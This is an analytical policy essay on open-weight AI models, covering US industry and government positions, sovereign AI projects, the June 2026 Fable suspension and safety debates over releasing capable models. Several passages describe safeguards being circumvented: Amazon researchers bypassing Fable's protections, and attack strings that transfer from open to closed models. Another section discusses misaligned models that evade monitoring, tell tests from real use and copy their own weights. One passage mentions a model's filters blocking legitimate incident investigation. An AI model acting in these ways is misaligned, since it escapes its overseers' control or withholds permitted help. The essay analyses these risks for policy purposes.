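The launch-day version of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* carries 25 names, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the French company Mistral. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. OpenAI signed soon afterwards, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. By 3 August, the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Google, Amazon and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, but not Anthropic.

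Most of the original signatories stood to gain from what they were asking for, as Lü (2026) details in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* ("25 giants raise the open-source flag: why are OpenAI and Anthropic silent?"). Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains customers as more people run models. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI but also rents out computers for open models, which keeps it from depending on one supplier. Meta's free models put pressure on closed competitors' prices. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that could never afford to train a large model. Lü attributes OpenAI's initial absence to its need to protect the income from its closed models before a stock market listing. OpenAI signed soon after the original signatories, which suggests that it did not see the letter as much of a threat.

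Wang (2026), in *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* ("An open letter that never mentions Chinese AI"), adds that a lobbying group called American Innovators Network signed alongside the two investment firms that led its creation, so some signatures overlap. Wang also challenges the letter's comparison with open-source software. A programmer can read source code line by line but can't read billions of numerical weights that way. Outsiders can still test an open model, but their tests can miss flaws nobody thought to look for.

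Eleven days after the letter, the White House exempted American open models from its framework for reviewing advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework, which the White House had shown to AI companies, would not cover open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) specified that the exemption covered models from US companies, and that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Xinhua, citing American media, added that the review was voluntary and aimed at closed models with the most advanced cyberattack abilities. Open models might face review later if their abilities jumped. Testing before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall them, so the exemption is a gamble that American ones will stay behind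 the frontier.

### Who makes American open models, and who pays

The United States has the means to lead in open models if its companies want to. Hedlin cites a count of 59 significant AI models from the United States in 2025, against 35 from China, and an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. But the American companies with the most capable models earn their money by selling access to them, and publishing the weights would let others sell access to the same models.

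Large companies have therefore tended to pay for open models out of another business. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 while continuing to sell its stronger models as a service. Meta, whose income comes from advertising, has published Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal device. Amazon, the largest cloud company, makes Ergo, which ranked ahead of every other American open-weight model in Sebastian Raschka's December 2026 comparison of benchmark scores. Nvidia, which profits when others use open models, announced in March 2026 that it would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models and the computing, research and developer community around them, according to Lü.

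Start-ups have no such business to draw on. Thinking Machines launched an open-weight model in July 2026, and Arcee AI offers one called Trinity Large Thinking. Reflection AI wants to become the leading American maker of advanced open models. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that the company agreed in May to supply models to the national laboratories. Investors have put far less into such start-ups than into OpenAI and Anthropic. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues, however, that Linux and Android became the basis of highly profitable products even though their code was open. It says open-model companies can earn money by hosting models, adapting them for individual customers and building agents.

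The federal government has begun to help make open models as well as use them. On 7 August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which invites companies and researchers to contribute models, scientific data and fine-tuning. Its first product will be Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific research. Argonne National Laboratory promises a technical report alongside the weights, and quotes Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, calling it a model "trained on the real work of the national laboratories". The government contributes mostly expertise and data. Arcee AI says in *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) that it has secured the computing power and will train the model and prepare it for release. The department's announcement mentions no payment to Arcee.

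### Proposals for an American lead

Washington's think tanks mostly agree that the United States needs stronger open models. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Williams (2026) warns that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* treats open models as a source of soft power and recommends increasing support for them and adjusting export controls. The proposals differ on what is holding American developers back.

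Brookings thinks the main danger is bad regulation. It opposes both rules that would penalise open models at home and a ban on Chinese ones, because competition gives American companies a reason to improve. It draws an analogy with electric cars, where high tariffs kept Chinese vehicles out of the United States. In its account, American buyers got higher prices and less choice while Chinese makers took over markets elsewhere. Hsu also opposes a ban and wants America and its allies to build open models at scale. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for developers who release weights.

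Hedlin sees a shortage of money and proposes an advance market commitment, a government promise to buy something that does not yet exist. The government would publish performance and safety standards for an open-weight model and pay a fixed sum to any American laboratory that met them. It would pay nothing for failures and take no shares in the companies, and private investors would have a reason to fund the attempt. Hedlin thinks the commitment would need to be tens of billions of dollars. Hedlin also proposes that agencies give preference to American open models when they need models they can adapt and host themselves, and that closed laboratories sell open laboratories the right to train on their models' outputs.

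Hedlin's diagnosis fits the evidence better. American developers were already free to publish their weights in 2025 and 2026, yet Chinese companies released most of the capable open models. Avoiding new restrictions would preserve that freedom but would not make publishing weights profitable. Public money might, although the government would have to set its standards well and could end up paying for models that Nvidia or Amazon would have released anyway.

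### The case against giving it away

The administration's support is uneven. In August 2026 the White House issued its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which updates the official list of critical and emerging technologies. The list has 14 areas, and the one for AI and autonomy has 12 entries, from robotics to foundation models. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, points out that open weights appear nowhere in the document, a year after the Action Plan had credited them with geostrategic value. The omission is weak evidence of opposition, because the list names technologies rather than ways of releasing them, so closed models are missing too, and the White House describes the entries as illustrative. It does suggest that open release had not become part of security officials' plans for staying ahead, though OSTP still had to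 produce a more detailed plan for AI.

A more serious objection, which NTIA set out in 2024 alongside the case for openness, is that open release gives American capability to rivals. A rival state that downloads a model can spend the money it saves on training elsewhere. Its engineers can study how the model works, and its army and intelligence services can use it without the developer knowing. Publishing the finished model also partly defeats the purpose of American chip controls. OpenAI told NTIA that it had been able to cut off state-backed hackers only because they were using its models through its own service.

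NTIA was not persuaded that this justified restricting open models. It noted that those hackers had chosen closed models, which suggests that rivals may use closed models even when open ones are available. It also said nobody knew how much American open models contributed to foreign military research.

The rise of Chinese open models has since weakened the objection in one respect, because an American release that merely matched Kimi K3 would give a foreign army little that it could not already download. But the best open model would be American only if a release clearly surpassed K3, and that would give the army something new. Leading therefore requires the kind of release that the dissenters fear most. Hedlin proposes that American developers remove the most dangerous abilities, such as those useful for cyberattacks and biological weapons, before they publish. If the removal lasted, it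 would address much of the worry about criminals and terrorists. It would do less about a rival state, which also gains from a model's general abilities in programming, planning and analysis, which are also what would make the model worth building on.

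## The position of other states: open models as a route to independence

According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, companies in the United States and China have built nearly all of the top-ranked AI models, and the two countries hold about 90% of the computing power needed to develop and run such models. Few other countries have a company that could lead the field with either open or closed models. Governments outside the United States and China promote open models mainly so that their hospitals, armies and businesses can use AI without a foreign supplier's permission.

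### What these governments mean by sovereignty

Governments call this aim AI sovereignty, but some define it more strictly than others. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) treats it as a range of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make its own decisions about AI. CNAS finds that most governments care more about being able to run, modify and govern a model at home than about having built it. The European Commission sets a stricter standard. Its *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) defines technological sovereignty as Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies. A ministry that runs Google's open model Gemma on its own servers would meet the looser standard but not the Commission's, because Europe did not develop the model. Much of the disagreement over whether to build national models comes from this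 difference in definitions.

Open models meet the looser standard of independence well, because a ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can keep its documents there. If it used an American company's service instead, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 would let American authorities compel the company to hand over the documents, even from a data centre in Europe. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, reports that concern about this law is growing even among American allies, and that mistrust of American control over data is pushing them towards open models and domestic computing.

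Having a model's weights also lets a country adapt it to its own language and institutions. Greece's Krikri, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Chile's Latam-GPT all started from Meta's Llama, according to Consensus Drift. Once a country has downloaded a model, nobody abroad can switch it off. Few governments had seen a model switched off from abroad before June 2026.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber-defence. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from using either one, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department, under its export-control powers. It also covered Anthropic's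 own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. It reports that many of them, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order cut foreigners off from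 Fable over something they could still do with a Chinese model.

On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days by the count in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so foreign governments could not attribute the episode to a dispute with one company.

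European politicians reacted within days. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, accepted that such models raise serious cybersecurity concerns but said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug any infrastructure they control (both in Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

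The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) calls the suspension the arrival of the "kill switch" that Europeans had been warning about. As an earlier, smaller case, it cites Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. The council adds that hosting an American service in France may give the country some leverage in negotiations but would not solve the problem, because the company that operates the service must still obey an order from Washington.

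An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, takes the opposite view, saying the episode was probably a security challenge that needs governance and "certainly not Europe's kill switch". The facts partly support this. The two models had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on them, and Americans lost access too. Nothing suggests that Washington meant to harm Europe. But a planner in Paris or Seoul should be concerned that one letter, sent without notice or a detailed explanation, was enough to stop a service worldwide the same night.

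The Decoder reported that European researchers disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted large joint investments in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. A contract with a supplier would have helped little in June, because Anthropic complied with the order even though it disagreed. A trade agreement might work better, since it would bind the government that issues such orders, but only if that government honored it when it believed its security was at stake.

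### How many governments are building, and on whose models

CNAS keeps the most complete public list of government responses, an index of "sovereign AI" projects outside the United States and China. Its count to January 2026, which Consensus Drift analyses, covers 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions. Fifty of them are language models. Forty of those 50 disclose how their developers made them:

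| Method | Projects |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 17 |
| Adapted from an existing open-weight model | 19 |
| Both | 4 |

The methodology for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) requires each project to have a documented government commitment and some material support. The minimum is low, at $2 million of public money for computing infrastructure and $250,000 for a model or dataset. Where a government publishes no budget, the researchers judge the project's scale from its hardware or model size. The index also includes projects that governments have announced but not started, so it is a better guide to how many governments want sovereign AI than to how much they have.

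Despite the number of projects, a few countries account for most of the spending. CNAS attributes about 90% of disclosed investment to the ten largest spenders, and nearly two-thirds to Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Most of the projects are for computing infrastructure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025.

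Governments that adapt a model usually choose an American one. In January's count, 23 projects used an existing base, and several used more than one, for a total of 36 base models. Llama accounted for 14, Mistral's models for 7, Gemma for 6, Alibaba's Qwen for 5 and OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper for 3. American companies supplied nearly two-thirds of the 36.

By mid-2026 the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that ten countries had joined in six months, all of them lower- or middle-income, including Ghana and Papua New Guinea. Projects that train models from scratch had reached about 40% of model projects, which CNAS attributes to fear that foreign suppliers could cut off access.

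Most of these governments also publish their models. Of the 50 language models in January's count, 26 had permissive licences, 11 came with restrictions such as a ban on commercial use, and 6 more had open releases planned. Only three were clearly closed, in Brazil, Oman and Vietnam. Letting others copy a model doesn't make the government that built it less independent, and publication lets local companies use what their taxes paid for.

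### From Seoul to Brussels

A group led by SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, trained A.X K1 from scratch under a science ministry programme and announced it in December 2025. The model has 519 billion parameters and uses 33 billion of them for each token. It was trained on about 10 trillion tokens from the web, books, computer code and Korean documents, according to its CNAS entry. Training took about 73 days on Nvidia H200 chips, starting with 1,024 and ending with 1,536. The ministry gave grants of undisclosed size, but SK Telecom obtained the chips itself. The company published the weights under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence.

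Training A.X K1 took a modest amount of computing by the standards of the largest developers. The total was about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter for each token. That is a fiftieth of the amount at which China's draft export catalogue would restrict a model. A middle-sized economy can afford a training run of this size. Matching the leading models would take far more computing, and their developers release new ones every few months.

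Switzerland also trained its own model, Apertus, from scratch. Its federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre and published the training code and data recipe along with the weights, which few commercial developers do. Apertus performs well below the leading models, but the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model is better at this than Meta's Llama Scout. With the right examples, a mediocre general model can become good at a narrow task like translation. Because the documents were confidential, the canton also had a reason to keep the work on machines it controls.

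India has more sovereign AI projects than any other country, with 11 in the index. In the first half of 2026 it added four computing programmes, including one of the country's largest AI clusters. At the Delhi AI summit that February, it presented models from two projects that CNAS had tracked since 2025: Sarvam, from a Bengaluru start-up that trains on government-subsidised chips, and Param2. *Consensus Drift* lists India, with Japan, Germany and Korea, among the countries trying to train models close to the frontier. CNAS judged in August that every sovereign model trained from scratch still lags far behind the frontier, and that about two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters.

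Singapore mostly adapts other developers' models. Its SEA-LION project began in late 2023 and aims to serve the languages of Southeast Asia, which the largest developers have tended to neglect. The team has released versions based on Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It has to repeat the fine-tuning each time it changes the base model, but it can reuse its language data and tests, which belong to Singapore.

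The United Arab Emirates spends much more, but one of its flagship models is still built on a foreign one. A university in Abu Dhabi and the technology group G42 developed K2-Think, a reasoning model like DeepSeek's R1, from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and released it in September 2025. Two months later, the index recorded a $3.54 billion government cloud in Abu Dhabi that runs on Oracle's platform and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips.

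The EU's Open Source Strategy aims to fund European open-source developers, persuade public bodies and companies to use their work, and give Europe more influence over technical standards. It does not set out to produce a particular model. The Commission published it on 3 June 2026, nine days before the suspension, as part of a package that also covers chips, cloud computing and data centres. The strategy uses "open source" to mean software whose source code is available under a recognised open licence, so it deals with operating systems and office programs as much as with AI. A footnote names Mistral's open-weight models as "a sovereign alternative to closed-source systems".

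The sums are small for such an aim. The Commission estimates that the strategy needs €2 billion in public and private money over seven years, or less than €300 million a year. It puts the EU's spending on mostly American proprietary software and services at €264 billion a year, nearly a thousand times as much. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that the package's headline sums are mostly targets for money still to be raised.

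The strategy's measures of success are also easy to meet. One indicator in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026) is the share of relevant EU funding calls that include open source or open models in their scope, which could reach 100% without any hospital adopting a European model. Two free-software groups, FSFE and April, want firmer commitments. FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) says success depends on binding rules and long-term funding, and April's *Despite its good intentions, the European Commission is missing the opportunity* (2026) criticises the Commission for refusing to give free software priority in the public sector.

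The EU may do more for open models by providing computing power. The Commission plans "AI gigafactories", each with the equivalent of at least 75,000 advanced AI chips, about 50 times as many as SK Telecom used. Whether they help European developers depends on who gets to use them. The French council warns that new data centres in France will not deliver sovereignty if American companies take most of the capacity.

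### Build a model, or build around one

Four months before the suspension, the London-based Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) advised middle powers against most of these national models. It argues that a model trained from scratch with scarce public money soon falls behind the frontier and becomes obsolete. It also expects most of the economic value of AI to come from using models in hospitals, factories and government offices, and thinks a country can capture that value with someone else's model. The institute would have governments spend on the things around the model instead:

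- a national programme to adapt and run open models
- the shared software tools that such work relies on
- high-quality datasets in fields that matter to the country
- public purchasing that favours open standards
- open benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) for particular sectors

Suppose a justice ministry wants an AI assistant for its courts. Under this plan, it would collect judgments, write a few thousand test questions with expert answers, and fine-tune whichever open model scores best. When a better model appeared, the ministry would run the same tests and repeat the fine-tuning. It would own the judgments and tests, which are specific to its country, and treat the model as replaceable.

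Ukraine is fine-tuning Gemma into a national model and collecting court documents, educational material and wartime archives as public datasets. Its acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, wrote in the paper's foreword that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box".

The French council rejects this advice. It says that giving up model development is risky because other people's models may not always be available, and it wants part of Europe's public computing power reserved for frontier research. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has proposed that the EU pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models and doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would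 justify the cost of an all-out race.

The choice between training a model and adapting a foreign one depends mainly on whether foreign companies will keep publishing good models. If they do, the Tony Blair Institute is right that most countries would waste money by training their own. But they may not, since Meta and Alibaba have both begun to hold models back. Mistral has gained few new government projects, and Consensus Drift found none announced in 2025 after Poland's PLLuM that February. Still, a country would run out of models to adapt only if all the main suppliers stopped publishing them, and each one that stops leaves more demand for the rest.

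For most states, the institute's plan is the better use of a small budget. A richer country, or a group sharing the cost, can reasonably train models too, as insurance. Doing so keeps people who know how to train a model in the country, and if the country publishes the result, its neighbours have another base model to choose from. A government will need the datasets and tests that the institute recommends whether or not it trains a model, so it can start with those and decide about a national model later.

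### Trading one supplier for another

The main objection to relying on open weights is that a country may escape one foreign power only to depend on another. Chinese models are now the most obvious example. Before 2025, Singapore's project was the only one in the index that used Qwen. Another project did so in each quarter of that year, and by mid-2026 Chinese models appeared in the sovereign projects of six countries, including American partners such as Thailand and the Emirates.

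The Tony Blair Institute describes two ways dependence could grow. A model may come bundled with a particular cloud service or brand of chip, as when Huawei marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud in South Africa. Or a country's businesses may build so many applications around one family of models that switching becomes expensive. American models can create both kinds of dependence too.

Defenders of open weights correctly reply that nobody can withdraw a model that a country has already downloaded, which is the important difference from what happened in June. If Beijing banned all further exports, the copies of Qwen in Bangkok and Abu Dhabi would keep working. But this argument applies only when the country holds the weights and can work with them unaided. Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM, relied on direct technical help from the Chinese company 01.AI and reportedly uses a proprietary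 Chinese base. If that help stopped, Kazakhstan might still have a working model but struggle to improve it.

A downloaded model also goes out of date. K2-Think started from Qwen 2.5 in 2025, and by late 2026 Alibaba had reached Qwen3.8. A country that stopped receiving updates would keep its current model while others improved. This might hardly matter for years in translation, but it could matter within months in cyber-defence, where attackers would be using newer models. The country could switch to another open model, and could do so fairly quickly if it had kept its own data and tests, as Singapore has.

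Hardware is harder to replace. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term. A national data centre makes a country less dependent on American cloud companies but more dependent on American chipmakers. Chips in a government's own building will keep working after an export ban, much as weights do, but they eventually fail and the country cannot add more. The Commission wants a European factory for advanced AI chips and expects that pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033.

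The options for a hospital in Lyon would look like this:

| How the hospital gets its AI | What a foreign order could stop at once | What it would lose over time |
|---|---|---|
| American closed model, through an API | The whole service | Everything, unless access returned |
| Open model, rented from an American cloud company | The hosting, until the hospital found another host | Updates, if the developer stopped publishing |
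| Foreign open model, on its own servers | Nothing | Updates and replacement chips |
| French or European open model, on its own servers | Nothing | Replacement chips |

The hospital gets most of the available protection by moving from the first row to the third, which requires buying and running the servers. The last row adds continued updates, but only as long as European governments or investors keep paying for new models, and the hospital may have to accept a weaker model in the meantime.

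## The safety arguments for and against releasing capable models

No order can switch off an open model running on a user's own servers, which protects a hospital from a foreign shutdown order but also lets a criminal group keep using its copy. People who accept this still disagree about whether releasing capable models makes the world safer, and few of them are simply for or against open models. Elizabeth Seger, for example, led a 2023 paper arguing that some models would be too dangerous to publish. In October 2026 Seger, by then at the Tony Blair Institute, said the clearest argument for open models was preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The two views are compatible because a person can fear both the release of the most dangerous models and a few companies controlling all the good ones.

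### The case against releasing every capable model

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, set out the early version of this case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes most of the same factual claims, although it does not recommend a policy. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication.
2. If someone later finds a flaw, the developer cannot repair every copy.
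3. Nobody can watch all the copies for misuse.
4. Users can remove the safeguards.
5. A published model can therefore do whatever its most harmful user can get out of it, for as long as copies exist.
6. The abilities of new models keep rising, and at some level they will let small groups cause extreme harm that society cannot yet prevent.
7. A developer that publishes every model will therefore publish a dangerous one at some point, and will be unable to take it back.

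Seger and colleagues use "extreme harm" to mean events such as a biological attack or the disruption of a power grid. One measure they cite is tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Hardly anyone disputes the first four claims. Even Z.ai, which publishes some of the strongest open models, accepts them. Its staff and the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide to managing the risks of such models. They note that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes money and skill, which limits direct misuse mainly to well-resourced groups. But a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, and then anyone able to run the altered copy can misuse it. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post, adds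 that many open developers built in few safeguards in the first place.

Publishing one model can also make others easier to attack. Seger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

The claim about rising abilities is harder to establish. Seger and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 probably did not yet pose extreme risks, but advised developers to assume that the next generation could. Companies have published several generations of open models since then. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. The report also put the best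 open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If both findings are right, open models should have reached a similar level by late 2026, with safeguards that users can remove. This makes the claim plausible but does not prove it, because failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding one.

The argument holds even if no single release is likely to cause a disaster. Suppose each release beyond some level of ability had a 1% chance of leading to one. After a hundred such releases, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. This calculation assumes the releases are independent, which they are not. Once one model with a given ability is public, a second with the same ability may add little danger.

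Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known person making this case in 2026, though he does not want a ban. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory safety tests before release for open and closed models alike. In September, Anthropic published a report arguing that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. Critics accuse Anthropic of trying to protect its business of selling access to closed models. It would gain from limits on its free competitors, which is a reason to check its evidence carefully.

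### A misaligned model that nobody can withdraw

Another danger comes from the model itself. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Researchers speak of loss of control when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The argument that open release worsens this danger has these steps:

1. A developer cannot be sure before release that a model is aligned, partly because models can increasingly tell a test from real use.
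2. After release, many different owners run copies, and nobody can make all of them stop.
3. A company that discovers misalignment in a closed model can withdraw it from every user at once.
4. Open release therefore turns a mistake that a company could have corrected into one that nobody can.

In 2023 Seger and colleagues listed some of the abilities such a model would need, including evading monitoring, acquiring money and computing power, and copying its own weights to other machines. They considered these more speculative than misuse by people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who build on an open model inherit any ability it has to evade monitoring.

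Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. This fairly describes the record, but a lack of past cases is weak reassurance about an event that might be irreversible.

A misaligned closed model could have access to more resources than an open one. Its developer runs it on large computing clusters and may use it to write the company's own code. A copy of Kimi K3 on a hospital's server can use only that server's chips, and the hospital can turn it off. Outsiders who have the weights may also notice signs of misalignment that the developer missed.

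Once a model is openly released, its developer can no longer withdraw it from all users, but release does not clearly make misalignment more likely. Withdrawal is most valuable if someone notices the misalignment while the model is still running only on its developer's machines. If a closed model had already copied itself elsewhere, its developer would be no better able to withdraw it than the publisher of an open model.

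### The case for release

Supporters of release also make an argument about safety:

1. Every developer misses flaws in its own models.
2. Outsiders can find and repair more of these flaws if they can examine and alter the weights.
3. Attackers will get capable AI whatever any one developer does, so defenders need models that they can adapt and run themselves.
4. If hospitals, banks and governments all depend on a few closed services, one failure can affect them all at once.
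5. For models below some level of danger, release therefore makes society safer than keeping the weights private.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is among the most prominent supporters of American open models, and the companies that signed the July 2026 industry letter make a similar case. Hedlin argues for safer American open models, saying the world will otherwise rely on Chinese ones.

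The claim about outside research has good support. Interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, often needs the weights. Testers who have the weights can also attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) counts more open research and testing among the advantages of open weights, but also argues that the models' risks are hard to manage.

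Seger and colleagues reply that a developer could give vetted researchers deep access to a closed model without publishing it. They acknowledge that this has a weakness they call "independence by permissions", in which researchers may be free to publish what they find but the company decides what they can examine. A company could also choose a friendly auditor. Open weights avoid both problems, although many academics lack the machines to run the largest models.

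The July break-in at Hugging Face supports the point about defenders, because a closed model's safety filters blocked the company's staff from investigating the attack. Attackers may also get weights that a developer keeps private. Meta limited its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights leaked a week later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen weights would carry the dangers of open ones, possibly without any of the precautions that a developer takes before publishing. It reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. The risk of theft makes closed models less safe than they appear, but a company can still improve its security, whereas it cannot take back weights it has published.

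The suspension of Anthropic's Fable model in June showed that a single decision can stop a service worldwide. But open models can create a shared weakness too. Tse and colleagues point out that if many applications use the same few base models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them. If a thousand hospitals ran the same open model, each would decide whether to shut down its own copy, but all of them would have the same flaw and each would have to install the fix itself.

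### Concentrated control as a danger in itself

Some supporters of release are less worried about flawed models than about who controls good ones. Their argument is this:

1. The most capable AI will give its owners great economic and political power.
2. If only a few companies or governments have it, other people will struggle to limit how they use that power.
3. Publishing weights puts the technology in many hands, and nobody can take it back.
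4. Release therefore protects against a danger that could be as lasting as the harm from misuse.

In this argument, irreversibility is an advantage. Emad Mostaque gave a similar reason for publishing his company Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, saying he did not want a "centralized, unelected entity" to control the most powerful technology in the world. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, opposes a regulator for AI models and objects to what he describes as Amodei's belief that frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute".

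Seger and colleagues distinguish four things people might want to share more widely: developing AI, using it, profiting from it and governing it. They think release does the most for development, because outsiders can study and change the model. It also helps people use AI for their own purposes, and it spreads profits because users do not have to pay the developer. It does the least for governance. A start-up in Nairobi can build a product on K3 and keep much of the income, but it has no say in what Moonshot trains next or whether the company will publish it. Training a rival would take money and chips few organisations have.

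Releasing models also does little to limit the power of a company that withholds its best one. If the public has last year's model and the company has this year's, the company's advantage depends on how much better the newer model is.

Open weights offer less protection against powerful governments than against dependence on a few companies. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian state will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. In Amodei's view, this danger is the same whether or not the state publishes its models. Open release elsewhere could also help such a state, since Seger and colleagues list surveillance among the possible misuses of capable models.

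### How far the comparison with software holds

The July letter, signed by Microsoft, Nvidia and many other companies, begins with the programmers who challenged closed software in the 1980s. Open-source software now supports most of the internet and underlies systems used by the American military. Its history suggests that software can become safer when many people examine it, and supporters of open models expect the same of AI.

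Public access helps researchers find problems in both open-source software and open models. Someone who finds a security hole in a free web server can point to the faulty line of code, but someone who finds that an open model will explain how to grow a dangerous virus can show only what the model does, because nobody can read its weights as a programmer reads code. Seger and colleagues still think openness is especially useful for problems like this one. Some abilities appear only when people fine-tune a model or connect it to other software, sometimes months after release, and a large community can try far more combinations than a single company.

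The comparison between server software and a model is weaker when it comes to fixing flaws. Programmers can usually fix a security hole in a server by rewriting a few lines of code, but a model's developer may not know which of its billions of parameters produce a dangerous answer. Further training may hide the answer without removing it.

The repair must then reach users. Many programs update automatically, and the plenty of people who still run old versions have a reason to update because the hole puts them at risk. But a safer version of the model does less than the old one, so anyone who wants the virus instructions will keep the old copy.

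Publication may still help defenders more than attackers. To judge this, Seger and colleagues use a set of questions from the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe:

- Would attackers or defenders have obtained the knowledge anyway?
- How well can each of them use it?
- How many people will work on a defence?
- Does an effective defence exist?
- How easily does it spread?

Disclosing a flaw in ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers can often find the flaw themselves, so disclosure gives them little, while a patch is easy to write and distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI models will favour attackers more as the models become more capable.

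Software and AI also differ in who suffers from a flaw. A business that runs a faulty web server is usually the victim, but a person who runs a model with its safeguards removed may be the attacker. The software comparison therefore works well for a hospital that wants to know about a model's flaws and will install a better version, but badly for deliberate misuse.

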